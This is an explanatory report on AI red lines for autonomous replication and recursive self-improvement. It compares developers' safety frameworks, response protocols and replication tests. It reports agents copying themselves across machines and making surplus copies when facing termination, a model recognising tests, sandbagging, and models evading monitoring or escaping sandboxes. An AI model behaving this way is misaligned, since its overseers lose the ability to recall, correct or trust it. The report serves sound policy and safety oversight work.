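# What happens after an AI system crosses a red line on self-replication or self-improvement

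## What the red lines are and what a response protocol contains

A red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a capability or behaviour that an AI system must not reach or show, either at all or without stated safeguards. Scientists, developers and governments have proposed many such lines, on matters from weapons to mass surveillance. Two of them concern autonomous replication and recursive self-improvement. Autonomous replication means that a system copies itself to other computers and runs there without human approval. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems develop better AI systems, which in turn develop better ones, with little or no human work.

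A red line matters only if crossing it leads to a response. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) included this in their definition in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, telling the researchers they interviewed that crossing a red line "should trigger a big response" from developers or governments. A response protocol specifies the actions, decision-makers and deadlines for such a response.

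### Two red lines

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them, so replicating one can be as simple as copying a file. In the simplest example, from *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), an agent (a model that can issue commands to a computer) copies the file containing its weights and starts a second instance. If the second instance runs on someone else's machine and nobody approved the move, the agent has replicated autonomously. Because the copy is exact, replication increases the number of systems without making them more capable.

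The main fear is that nobody could recall the copies. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but has no such control over a copy on someone else's machine, and that copy may make others before anyone finds it. OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, all treat self-replication as a key capability in scenarios where people lose control of AI. Palisade Research reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that, in a test, three models with freely downloadable weights could copy themselves in full from machine to machine, and that the copies then did the same.

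Recursive self-improvement is the older idea. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, traces it at least to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Conitzer also gives an example of a single step. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train as large a language model from scratch as it could, and it did so without further help. When he asked for improvements, it tested several, with some success. The process was not recursive, because the new model was far weaker than the system that built it. It would be recursive if the new model were better than its builder and could do the same job again.

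How close developers have come to recursive self-improvement depends on how much human work the definition allows. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and states that "we are not there yet". Yet as of May 2026, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the term more loosely in 2026 when he said that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" (quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). The two statements are compatible, since the first refers to full autonomy and the second to the beginnings of the process. But a rule that relies on the term would give opposite answers depending on which sense its drafters meant.

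In 17 of the 25 interviews that Field and colleagues held with researchers in August and September 2025, the interviewee worried that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. One professor expected that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would then try to remove the humans. Anthropic describes the same bottleneck in its own work, where review sets the pace if engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Keeping a person in the loop may not help much either. Conitzer compares the reviewer to a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. Judges already tend to defer to such programs, and a reviewer would find it even harder to refuse a superhuman system that argues its successor is safe.

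In 16 of the 25 transcripts, interviewees raised technical doubts about explosive growth, such as limits on computing power or data, but only two interviewees clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement itself. The sample was small and not random (the team invited 182 people), and the interviews predate the advances of 2026, so they are better evidence of what worries researchers than of how likely those worries are to come true.

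### The Beijing statement of March 2024

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, paired the two lines. The second meeting took place in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 technical and governance experts signed the resulting statement, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that the scientists also presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically.

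IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines. The first, "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", is that an AI system must not "be able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve the step and help to carry it out. This covers both making exact copies and creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". The other four lines concern power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, and deception of a system's designers or regulators.

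The phrase "be able to" makes this a line about ability, so a model that could copy itself unaided has crossed it, even if it has never done so. The signatories also required human assistance as well as approval, which rules out an arrangement in which a person merely signs off on work that the system can do alone. Later writers have tended to drop both details. Field and colleagues, for example, quote the line as a rule that no system "should copy or improve itself" without approval, which limits what a system does rather than what it can do. The models in the Palisade test have arguably crossed the line as originally worded, depending on how much of the human set-up counts as assistance. They have not crossed the shortened version, because people arranged the copying.

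Self-replication is also easier to define than self-improvement. Supporters of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for an international agreement by the end of 2026, argue in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* that self-replication suits a clear technical definition because it consists of identifiable actions and outcomes. That seems right, but it is much less clear that self-improvement does, since the human share of the work shrinks gradually and no single action marks the crossing.

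The Beijing statement does not say what should happen after a crossing. Its roadmap is about prevention. Governments would register large models and training runs, make access to global markets depend on meeting common standards, and put the burden on developers to show that their systems will not cross the red lines. Six months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* added that experts and safety authorities should establish incident reporting and contingency plans, but it did not say what the plans should contain.

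### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise that "if a model can do X, we will do Y", made before any model can do X. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). By then Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety frameworks along these lines, and sixteen companies had said they would do the same.

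In Karnofsky's worked example, the tripwire capability is being able to advise a malicious novice well enough to give that person a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. If a model has that capability, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Until the developer can meet those conditions, it should not deploy the model or even keep it. Since tests are imprecise, Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that these restrictions apply once tests suggest that the capability is near. A commitment on replication could work the same way. If tests suggested that a model was close to being able to copy itself to outside computers, the developer would stop running the model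 until it had controls that would keep the weights on its own systems.

The form is attractive because people who disagree about the future can agree on it. Those who expect the dangerous capability to arrive soon get early safeguards, and those who think it will never arrive give up little beyond the cost of testing. Karnofsky acknowledged that voluntary promises will not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that regulation and probably international coordination would have to follow. He also noted that the form suits risks that people can prevent, rather than ones they can only notice and react to.

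### Capability and event

As that last reservation suggests, much of the response depends on whether the trigger is a capability finding, meaning that a model could replicate or improve itself, or an event, meaning that it did.

The usual if-then commitment covers a model that could copy itself, but is little help once the model has done so. When a developer's tests show that a model could copy itself, the weights are still on the developer's own machines. The developer has time to tighten security, restrict the model's network access or stop its training, and can do all of this alone. Once the model has copied itself to outside computers, none of those steps affects the copy. The developer then quickly needs help from other people, including the owners of the affected machines. It also cannot rely on the model's safety training because, as Karnofsky points out, anyone who holds a model's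 weights may be able to undo its trained refusals.

The evidence differs too, because an event proves that a model has the capability, while a model with no recorded events may have it but never have had the opportunity to use it. Tests can miss an ability that better prompting or extra tools would bring out, and Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever be able to rule out a tripwire capability completely.

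The distinction is harder to draw for self-improvement. A model that escapes has presumably acted against its developer's wishes, but a model that builds its successor will most likely do so because the developer told it to. The event is then part of an ordinary research programme and sets off no alarm. It may also be hidden from the public. In the interview study, 17 of the 25 researchers expected AI companies or governments increasingly to reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* observes that rules that apply only when a company releases a model to the public do not cover this kind of work.

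### The six parts of a protocol

A complete protocol for any kind of crossing has six parts: a trigger, a person or body that decides, an action, notice to others, an exception, and a condition for restarting. If the protocol doesn't name who decides, a worrying test result can sit in a report while work continues. If it doesn't set a condition for restarting, the halt lasts only as long as the developer finds convenient.

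Nuclear power offers a fully specified example. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* requires every American reactor's licence to include safety limits. These limits bound process variables to protect the barriers against a release of radioactivity. The table compares the rules that apply when a reactor exceeds such a limit, as of July 2026, with Karnofsky's weapons example.

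| Part | What it settles | Karnofsky's if-then example | US reactor rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which finding or incident starts the response | Tests suggest that the model has the tripwire capability or is near it | A process variable exceeds a safety limit |
| Decision | Who declares the trigger met | Left open; in practice the developer | The plant operator, with no discretion over whether to shut down |
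| Action | What stops or changes | No deployment or storage without the safeguards | The operator shuts the reactor down |
| Notice | Who else must know, and by when | Left open | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, within four hours of the start of the shutdown |
| Exception | When the rule gives way, and on whose authority | An optional escape clause if a rival outside the commitment is close to a more capable model | An emergency in which public safety immediately requires a departure; at least a licensed senior operator must approve it first |
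| Restart | What must be true, and who confirms it | The safeguards are in place; the developer judges | The operator has reviewed the cause, and the Commission authorises operation |

The reactor rules spell out in detail the parts that Karnofsky's example leaves open. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires an operator that uses the emergency exception to tell the Commission within one hour, a shorter deadline than it would face if it followed the rules. The operator must keep reporting during the event, including any plant behaviour it does not understand. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) covers only who may approve a departure: at least a licensed senior operator, or a more senior person if one is available.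 The Code of Federal Regulations has a second exception, for national security emergencies, which only an act of Congress or an order or directive from the President can establish. Neither exception depends on what a competing plant is doing.

These rules may change. *Navigating Nuclear* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Commission is working under a presidential order to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The rules would also have to be adapted for AI. A reactor stays where it is when its operator shuts it down, but a halt at a developer's data centre does not stop a copy of a model that is already running elsewhere. The trigger is probably the hardest part to adapt. Plant operators can measure pressure and temperature directly, and automatic devices must correct abnormal values before they reach the safety limit. AI developers have to infer from tests how close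 a model is to copying itself or building its successor. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues thought this difficulty was inherent, because making a red line more concrete also makes it less closely related to the danger that prompted it.

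## Deciding that a line has been crossed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each defined a threshold at which AI systems contribute so much to AI research that ordinary safeguards no longer suffice. Each company's threshold can be reached through automation, where a model could do the researchers' work, or through acceleration, where AI progress itself speeds up. The companies disagree about how large the speed-up must be and what baseline to measure it against, and each decides for itself whether its threshold has been crossed. For self-replication, by contrast, outside researchers ran the tests and announced that a red line had been crossed, but no halt followed.

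### OpenAI's two indicators

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. OpenAI promises to halt further development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards.

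A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator, meant as an early warning, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator, which measures the effect afterwards, is a model "causing a generational model improvement" in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is an improvement equivalent to the step from o1 to o3 in four weeks.

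Suppose that "several months" means six. At five times the 2024 speed, there would be 30 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before the lagging indicator fires, two years' worth more than without the speedup. If "several" means three, there would be 15 months' worth. At four weeks per generation, six months would also be enough for six successive generations, each able to help build the next.

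The calculation also favors OpenAI because it assumes that development jumps from normal speed to fivefold speed and stays there. If the speed had instead risen steadily over the previous six months, it would have averaged three times normal, adding another 18 months of progress. A critique published in May 2026 rounded the original result, without this gradual increase, up to about three years.

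OpenAI's threshold would be hard to check against events. The company does not define a generation beyond its one example, say how to compare one release with another, or specify how many months "several months" means. Recent gains have come largely from the later stages of training, such as teaching models to reason and use tools, and researchers measure those gains less precisely than gains from larger training runs. An outsider could not establish when the several months began, and two well-informed people inside the company might reasonably disagree about it.

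The leading indicator should make up for this delay, but OpenAI gives no test or comparison group for a superhuman research scientist. On a strict reading, an agent would count only once it did research better than the best people, and a model could speed up AI research a great deal before then. Of the 25 AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 15 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected the ideas to be harder to automate. A model that ran experiments superbly but chose them no better than a good doctoral student would arguably not meet the leading indicator, and OpenAI would then have only the lagging one.

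OpenAI's framework allows it to act sooner. The company requires extra safeguards during development for any model it forecasts will reach Critical, and it starts work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. These provisions weaken the criticism that OpenAI would wait 30 months before acting, but they depend on someone making the forecast, and the framework does not specify what evidence would require one. When OpenAI published this version in April 2025, it expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached Critical in any category.

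### Doubled progress and "substantial" acceleration

Anthropic sets a lower threshold for acceleration, a doubling, and rewrote the definition twice between February and July 2026. In February it described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that readers could take this to mean either that AI capabilities advance twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. The company meant that capabilities advance twice as fast, which is harder to achieve because doubling the research effort does not necessarily double the progress. For example, experiments may still have to wait for computing power.

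Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, an increase of 9 × 9 = 81 times. On the same scale, the fivefold speed in OpenAI's lagging indicator would fit five such years into one, an increase of about 59,000 times (9⁵). The two companies use different baselines, so this is only a rough indication of how far apart their thresholds are.

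In April, Anthropic's baseline was the rate of progress it would expect if AI contributed little to AI research. Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), progress must also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI.

Suppose, for example, that effective scale used to grow ninefold a year, that people working alone could now manage only threefold because the easy gains have run out, and that help from AI keeps growth at ninefold. Ninefold growth is two successive threefold increases, so progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI. That meets the April comparison but fails the July one, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic defends this outcome by arguing that a steady trend is a reason to expect more of the same, since whatever is slowing the human contribution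 may continue to offset the contribution from AI.

That is a fair argument about speed. But in this example AI already accounts for half of the progress, and people may be losing their understanding of how the research works while total progress looks normal. The July definition would not cover that loss, which is close to what many of the interviewed researchers feared.

Both versions also require that the doubling plausibly come in large part from automated research rather than from more staff or computing power. The April version required only that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, but since July this has to seem likely. Anthropic's test can still be met much earlier than OpenAI's, because it counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one that it observes, and it sets no minimum number of months.

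Anthropic's models cross the line by the automation route if they could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what those staff cost. Until February 2026 the company also had a much lower threshold, called AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate entry-level research work. On February 10 it found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that ruling it out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the threshold. The timing may look suspicious, but crossing AI R&D-4 would mainly have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, and it must now cover that risk in regular published reports anyway.

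According to the July changelog, the acceleration threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Even the better-measured trends in AI are known only imprecisely. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how long algorithmic progress takes to double the efficiency of the first and largest stage of training, and its 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The top of that range is about three times the bottom, so a doubled rate of progress would fit inside it but a fivefold rate would not. Anthropic's lower threshold gives earlier warning, but crossing it is harder to tell from noise, at least by this measure.

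Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets no numerical threshold. A model reaches the company's acceleration level once people have used it in AI development and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". This level depends on what has already happened rather than on what the model could do. To reach the automation level, a model must be able to do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities", at roughly comparable cost. The word "any" leaves it unclear whether the model must be able to replace every such team or only one.

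Unlike the other two, Google DeepMind has a formal buffer. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly below each critical level, to flag that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. After an alert, the company analyses the risk and draws up a response plan. If it concludes that the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may be to move the alert threshold.

| Developer | Automation | Acceleration | Who decides |
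|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A model generation in one fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | An internal advisory group recommends; company leadership decides |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Twice the rate expected without AI, and twice the fastest earlier rate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
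| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | A model could do the work of any Google team improving AI, at comparable cost | "Substantially" faster than historical rates | An internal governance function, which the framework does not name |

### Concrete lines and what they miss

In May 2026, critics of OpenAI's wording proposed a trigger that anyone could check. It uses the "time horizon" that the evaluator METR publishes for leading models, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A developer would halt when that horizon passed two months, as measured by an independent body. The threshold comes from a rough guess at how long a good researcher without AI needs to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference will accept. Time horizons were then doubling about every three and a half months, which put the trigger perhaps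 two years away.

Such a trigger would be much easier to apply than a "generational improvement", but it would need to specify whether two months means working time (about 350 hours) or calendar time (about 1,460 hours). The difference is two doublings, which at the pace just given would move the halt by about seven months. A short time horizon would not guarantee safety, because thousands of agents working on day-long tasks might speed up research a great deal without any of them completing a two-month project. A forecasting researcher described the general problem to Field and colleagues: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the feared intelligence explosion.

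The participants in that study included seven researchers working at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics; the rest came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Of the 25, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet they were divided on whether red lines were a good response, and even supporters saw difficulties. One company researcher called verifying that developers were keeping to such rules "a nightmare". Another difficulty was that improvement by software is nothing new, since even a program that optimises other programs could count as an example.

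One former company researcher also said that a line set too early could handicap useful work and a line set too late would be useless. A current company researcher expected any fixed threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might pass it without much consequence. But another participant who had left a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That is probably the best argument for red lines, because a crude rule leaves little to argue about when there is a lot to lose by stopping.

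Almost all the participants favoured measures based on transparency, and five clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds. One wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring, so that outsiders could see what was happening and decide what to do as things developed. Reporting does not remove the need for a trigger, because someone must still decide which reports justify a halt. The division between participants is only a rough guide to opinion, because the team used Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort the transcripts by position and left out those without a clear view.

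### Who makes the finding

At OpenAI, a model first goes through automated tests with pass marks set in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, which may accept them or order deeper investigation. The group applies "holistic judgment" to all the evidence, so the test scores alone do not determine its finding. The company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Outside evaluators take part if OpenAI decides that a model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

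In practice, outsiders have been more involved in some categories than in others. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document released with the model, named outside evaluators for biological risks, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), but none for self-improvement.

Later documents do not clearly close this gap. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, presents the model as the company's first public release to meet the High threshold for self-improvement. The wording is "we determined", which does not attribute the finding to any outside body. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate headings for independent testing under weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, but not under AI R&D. Outsiders may still have contributed to either assessment.

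OpenAI declared that GPT-6.2 had reached High when it could have disputed this, which is some evidence of candour. But High requires only stronger security and did not prevent the release. The same card, as thezvi quotes it, also rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. The Critical rating is better evidence of candour than the High rating, but it does not show what OpenAI would do if declaring Critical meant a long halt.

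A practical reason for keeping the assessment in-house is that the best evidence on whether AI is speeding up research is in a company's own records of who did what and how long it took. Google DeepMind similarly says that it may judge its research thresholds partly by its own progress, because it does not expect others to put significantly more effort into such work. But this is as much a reason to give outsiders access to the records as it is to exclude them. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company's approach still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

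Of the developers' policies, Anthropic's gives outsiders the largest role. It requires a full external review when a risk report covers a model past the automated R&D threshold and the public version omits important information. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish their disagreements, but they cannot overrule the chief executive. The requirement also applies only after Anthropic concludes that the model is past the threshold, so it would not trigger a review if the company wrongly concluded that a model fell short. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, can request a review at any time, which partly addresses this gap. Anthropic writes that third parties should ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

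A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real work, even if an outside evaluator runs the test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did.

### Tests of replication

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems had already passed the red line on self-replication. Each system combined a model with software that let it plan, run commands on a computer and read the results. The researchers told each system to replicate itself and gave it no further help. A trial counted as a success only if a separate, working copy was running at the end. The system built on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 succeeded in 50% of trials, and the one built on Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 succeeded in 90%. In a 2025 follow-up, the group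 reported that 11 of 32 systems had replicated themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

These systems had access to their own weights and to a computer on which to start the copy, so they did not have to break into anything. The tests therefore showed that fairly modest models could carry out the technical steps of copying themselves, which bears directly on the words "able to" in the Beijing statement. They did not show that a model could escape a developer's data centre or keep itself running once its owner noticed.

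In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families that separately test the abilities involved in self-replication: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of model weights, installing a copy on new machines and keeping it running there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, scored above 50% in 15 families, and in 9 when only the hardest versions counted. The score is lenient because it credits a model that succeeds at least once in ten attempts. Models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but were improving quickly.

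The Fudan and RepliBench results are compatible, because Fudan tested the whole process in an easy setting and the British institute tested the parts separately in harder ones. Neither measured whether a model would replicate without being told to. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested this in 2025 by giving 21 models realistic jobs, such as managing the load on a computer service, in which making copies was a legitimate tool. They then checked whether the agents made more copies than the job needed, including when they faced termination. More than half of the models exceeded the researchers' threshold for risk. This is evidence about the models' tendency to replicate rather than their ability to escape, because the agents already had the means to create copies.

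The 2026 Palisade Research test was harder than the Fudan one because its models had to hack into other machines before copying themselves. That answers one objection to the Fudan work, although Palisade's researchers still chose the targets and arranged the experiment.

No public halt followed the Fudan announcement. Meta and Alibaba had already released the weights of both models, so neither company could have recalled them, and the researchers had no authority to make anyone stop. Each developer's framework covers its own models and includes no procedure for responding when a university reports that another developer's model has crossed a line.

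The developers were meanwhile loosening their own rules on replication. In October 2024, two months before the announcement, Anthropic had replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a "checkpoint" that led to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards, because it had decided that the abilities it originally had in mind did not justify those safeguards. Neither its current policy nor Google DeepMind's has a separate threshold for replication.

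In April 2025, four months after the announcement, OpenAI moved replication from its tracked risks to a list of research topics. It said its account of how replication would cause harm was not yet mature enough. For this topic, OpenAI's listed response is to make replication a tracked risk again. Its definition also excludes replication that uses abilities tracked elsewhere, such as hacking. A model that spread as Palisade's did would therefore fall under OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds rather than a rule on self-replication.

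## What developers have promised to stop

In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to stop work on an AI model altogether if they could not keep its risks within limits. The British and South Korean governments announced the promise at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the signatories. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and one Chinese company, Zhipu.

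Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would define when a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, if mitigations could not keep a risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' commitments to halt their models.

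The promise is broad, covering development as well as release, and it depends on whether the risk is actually below the threshold. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, after consulting governments and others, and judge whether their models stay below them. The promise also applies only if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the threshold. A company that has no adequate safeguard today but expects one in six months could argue that this condition is not met and continue training. The signatories also left themselves room to change their approaches, citing the "evolving state of the science" in the text that *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces.

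A more recent joint promise is weaker on this point. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. These additions are useful because a company has to notice a crossing before it can stop, but the reported terms don't name a capability at which work must stop. The accord is not legally enforceable, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder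 attended the meeting without signing.

### Release, internal deployment and training

The phrase "develop or deploy" does not distinguish between three things a developer can stop separately: releasing a model to the public, letting its own staff and systems use it, and training it. This distinction matters a great deal for both red lines.

OpenAI now manages research, internal use and release separately. In its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the main protection during research is a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what a model can reach. Once staff begin to use the model, the company relies more on testing the model's alignment and monitoring its behaviour. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, by the Chinese technology site IT之家, it does so because staff can give the model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and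 internal infrastructure. At release, the company must also deal with misuse by a very large number of people.

Internal deployment matters most for recursive self-improvement. If a company withholds a model from the public but lets it design experiments and write training code, the process continues. It may speed up, because computing power that would have served customers becomes available for research. Stopping the model's training does not solve the problem either, since staff can still use the last saved version to build its successor.

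What a developer would need to stop to prevent self-replication depends on where the model could escape. Customers who use a model through a chat service never hold its weights, so stopping that service does little to prevent the model from copying itself. Customers who run agents give it more opportunities. An agent working inside the company may have much easier access to the weights and to spare computers. Training also carries some risk, because developers now train models by having them act in simulated workplaces and computer systems, and a model could escape through a flaw in the sandbox.

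A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version, from December 2023, defined deployment as the ways of releasing a technology "for external impact" and development as the activities that enhance the technology. Some internal use fits neither definition, such as employees using a model to draft contracts. Employees who used it for AI research would arguably be doing development, because their work enhances the technology. A halt to development would then cover the internal use that matters most for self-improvement. However, the definitions applied to only one passage of the 2023 text, and OpenAI did not carry them into the current version.

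### OpenAI's halt

OpenAI has made the most explicit promise about self-improvement. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". It makes the same promise for biological and chemical weapons and, in slightly different words, for cybersecurity.

Read alone, this sentence requires OpenAI only to write down its safeguards. For example, OpenAI could end the halt after writing that a Critical model must run on machines with no route to the internet, even if it had not yet disconnected any machines.

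The rest of the framework supports a stricter reading. It repeatedly requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, and safeguards that exist only on paper cannot do that. The two rules probably apply in turn, so development stops until OpenAI has written the standard and may then continue only under safeguards that work. OpenAI's first framework was clearer. It scored models after mitigation and allowed further development only of those that scored High or lower, so OpenAI could not continue developing a model that still scored Critical with its safeguards running.

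OpenAI's conduct in 2026 also fits the stricter reading. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted a large training run after new safety and security requirements "were put in place". Amelia Glaese, a vice president at the company, said that the teams affected by the pause could not continue until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This is evidence of what OpenAI's managers chose to do, but the framework still contains the looser sentence, which managers could rely on to choose differently.

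Even on the stricter reading, the promise is incomplete, because the framework sets no standard for safeguards at the Critical level. Its lists of safeguards are illustrative and describe what OpenAI would want at the High level. After a crossing, the company would have to write the Critical standard and then judge whether it had met it. A commentary on this version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" even for the High-level safeguards against misuse.

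The halt might also never begin. If OpenAI writes a Critical standard before any model reaches Critical, it will already have specified the safeguards that would end the halt. OpenAI expected to revise the framework before then, and the halt was a backstop in case a model reached Critical first.

In cybersecurity, the capability did arrive first. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Two weeks later, still using the 2025 definitions, it designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the safety documentation that the company thinks should be required before any frontier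 reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify them. It had not published a rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December, so the April 2025 version would still govern a crossing on self-improvement.

That text is also unclear about what must halt. "Further development" could mean training only the model that crossed the line, any research that model helps with, or all work on equally capable models. Halting only that model's training would be of little use, because a model that can automate AI research poses its main risk through the other models it helps to build.

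The omission is easier to see one stage earlier, at the High rating. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) before large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity, but its table of safeguards lists only security controls for one rated High in self-improvement. OpenAI does apply the framework to significant agents that it uses only internally, so such a model would still be assessed. But it is odd that the self-improvement category, which concerns AI research, has no rule of its own for using the model in AI research.

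Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates decides whether to stop. That person appoints the Safety Advisory Group, may act without its advice, and may accept any remaining risk. The group aims to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating risks". The board can reverse a decision, but someone first has to bring the matter to its attention. The framework includes a fast track for urgent cases but sets no deadline for a halt to take effect.

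OpenAI has a second set of rules for its legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It is the company's safety framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and it summarises the company's framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The document has three tiers for loss of control. A model in the highest tier outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can evade monitoring. One example is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", which comes close to autonomous replication. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they cover risks related to self-improvement.

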